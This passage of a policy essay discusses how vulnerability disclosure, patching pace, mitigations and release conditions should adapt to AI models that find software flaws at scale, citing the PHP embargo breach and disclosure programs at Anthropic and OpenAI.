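Maintainers decide which organizations to tell about a flaw early by considering how well each can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. They apply the same criteria to comparable organizations and tell each one only what it needs for its job. The group reconsiders the disclosure schedule if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals too much, or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

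The plan would have avoided several mistakes in earlier cases. Its criteria would have given Debian and FreeBSD a strong claim to early notice of Spectre and Meltdown, and governments would have heard before the public. A search for related flaws might have caught Fragnesia, which a patch for an earlier flaw had introduced. Letting maintainers decide also answers part of Schneier's complaint about AI companies choosing whom to protect.

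The participants in the PHP case kept the flaws secret for most of two months, but Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the flaws leaked a day before their planned disclosure. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the effort a model of cooperation in some ways, but writes that it broke down at the decisive moment. By then, many sites had gone offline as a precaution.

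Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, accused the software supplier Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny and that Lorenc made the wrong decision.

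Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches. This gives Lorenc some support on the facts, but it doesn't show whether the attacker found the flaws independently or learned of them from a leak. It also doesn't settle whether he was right to act alone, since an early fix from one supplier puts other suppliers' customers at risk. OpenAI's plan lets the group move the date once attacks begin, and it would work better if the members agreed in advance on what evidence is enough and who decides.

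The last stage was difficult too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had installed.

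The plan's main limit is the amount of work it takes. A large coalition spent two months on two flaws. At that rate, ten such coalitions working all year could handle about 120. OpenAI expects critical findings to "increase sharply in the coming months", and its own Linux run turned up 948 flaws at once. The five stages therefore suit the few flaws that endanger a large part of the internet, and somebody has to pick those out from thousands of others.

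### Reporting at the maintainers' pace

For the rest, finders can limit their reports to a pace maintainers can handle, as Anthropic has promised to do. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar approach. Work on each project begins with a conversation with its maintainer, and engineers review the findings first, then help write patches and tests. The approach therefore adds capacity as well as controlling the flow of reports.

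Pacing reports helps maintainers but doesn't slow down attackers. Suppose a finder knows of 100 flaws in one project and reports two a week, and the maintainer fixes each one as it arrives, so the last report goes out after almost a year. If others rediscover flaws at 20 percent a year, they will find about 10 of the 100 before the maintainer fixes them. At 10 percent every 30 days, they will find about 42. Finders should therefore report the most dangerous and most easily found flaws first, and tell the maintainer how many more are waiting so that the maintainer can ask for help or retire an old feature. A maintainer who sees only two reports a week may not realize that there is a problem.

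Maintainers of critical open-source projects can also apply to Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans their code with Anthropic's strongest models and sends the findings straight to them. They presumably have some time to deal with the results, and they can check new code before many people depend on it. This gives a volunteer project a little of the control that Mozilla had over its own search. The findings are exempt from Anthropic's new deadlines because no human has reviewed them, which is fair to the maintainers but also removes the pressure to fix anything.

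Neglected projects are the least likely to join any opt-in program, so somebody else has to adopt or replace them, or pay a maintainer.

### Protection without a patch

When repairs can't keep up, operators can reduce the harm in other ways. Silvanovich advises vendors to plan for a serious flaw becoming public before they have a patch, since defenders may not be the first to find it. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* recommends other controls for systems that operators can't patch without interrupting essential services.

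Unlike patches, some of these measures can protect against many flaws at once. If a water company disconnects a control computer from the internet, a remote attacker can't reach it directly, however many flaws it has. Strong login checks and limits on what each account can do also help, even if no one knows which flaw an attacker will use.

Removing software helps in the same way. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and in 15 minutes it found 13 weaknesses, including an insecure version of a common code library. He then asked it to fix them, which took about an hour and included removing the library. A hospital can't change its systems that casually, but it may have features it could do without.

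Narrow emergency measures are less reliable. Switching off one part of Linux stopped Copy Fail but not Dirty Frag. A filter written for one flaw can also reveal that flaw to an attacker who studies it, so security companies have to time its release carefully. Switching off a feature that people need is only a temporary solution.

OpenAI has raised two more drastic possibilities. One is to let governments or operators use a flaw to repair machines that they own or may legally manage but can no longer log in to. The other is a permanent scan of the whole internet that warns site owners or patches their systems directly. The warnings would be useful, as the confusion over PHP showed. Automatic repair is much riskier. A bad patch could take thousands of sites offline, and whoever controlled the system could use it to attack other people's servers.

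### Tying release to repairs

A developer could promise to release a model only after defenders had fixed a set share of the known flaws. This condition would fit the purpose of an early-access window better than one based on the state of the safeguards, and partners would know what they were working toward.

Delaying a model's release until the flaws it finds are fixed would be hard. At the pace recorded between May and November, open-source maintainers would need almost three more years to fix the flaws in 80 percent of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. A rival would release a comparable model long before then. The slowest projects could also hold up everyone else, much as a slow vendor does in an ordinary embargo.

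The share is also easy to manipulate. If defenders have fixed 500 of 1,000 known flaws and then find another 1,000, the share drops from half to a quarter, although users are no worse off. A developer that wanted to release its model would therefore have a reason to stop looking. Somebody would also have to decide thousands of times whether a flaw was fixed, which Project Zero has found to be too much work.

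A narrower promise might work. The developer could wait for patches to the most serious flaws in a few dozen of the most important programs, then allow a fixed time for people to install them. An outside body could judge whether the condition had been met, and a release deadline would stop one vendor from delaying everyone. The developer should still need adequate safeguards, since fixing these flaws would leave most software unrepaired.

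### Using the time before rivals catch up

Other proposals accept that time is limited. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that governments should use this period to prepare, because trying to stop the spread permanently would probably fail and would require too much control over people's computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls much the same thing a "defender's window", a brief and possibly temporary advantage.

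Differential access can make better use of that time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out three versions in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Depending on how dangerous a tool is, developers can promote it among defenders, manage access to it in tiers, or deny it to everyone except a few vetted users. Glasswing began close to the third version and later moved to tiered access.

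Mythos Preview's short lead over open-weight models supports Toner's view that the period is limited. A developer may also notice too late that it has started. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brockman admitted the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

Access alone would have left most of the open-source backlog unpatched. In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 genuinely serious flaws in open-source code. To fix them all in the 21 weeks before GLM-5.3 became available, maintainers would have needed to patch about 186 a week, eight times the pace that Anthropic recorded for flaws of every severity. If each of Trail of Bits' 64 proposed changes had fixed one serious flaw, three teams working at that speed could have written enough patches, but maintainers would still have had to review and release them.

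In an open letter, OpenAI asks governments to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments hands-on help along with AI tools. OpenAI sells such tools, so it benefits if governments take this advice. But the most important part of the proposal is money for engineers and maintainers, because it allows more repairs in a period that no single developer can extend.
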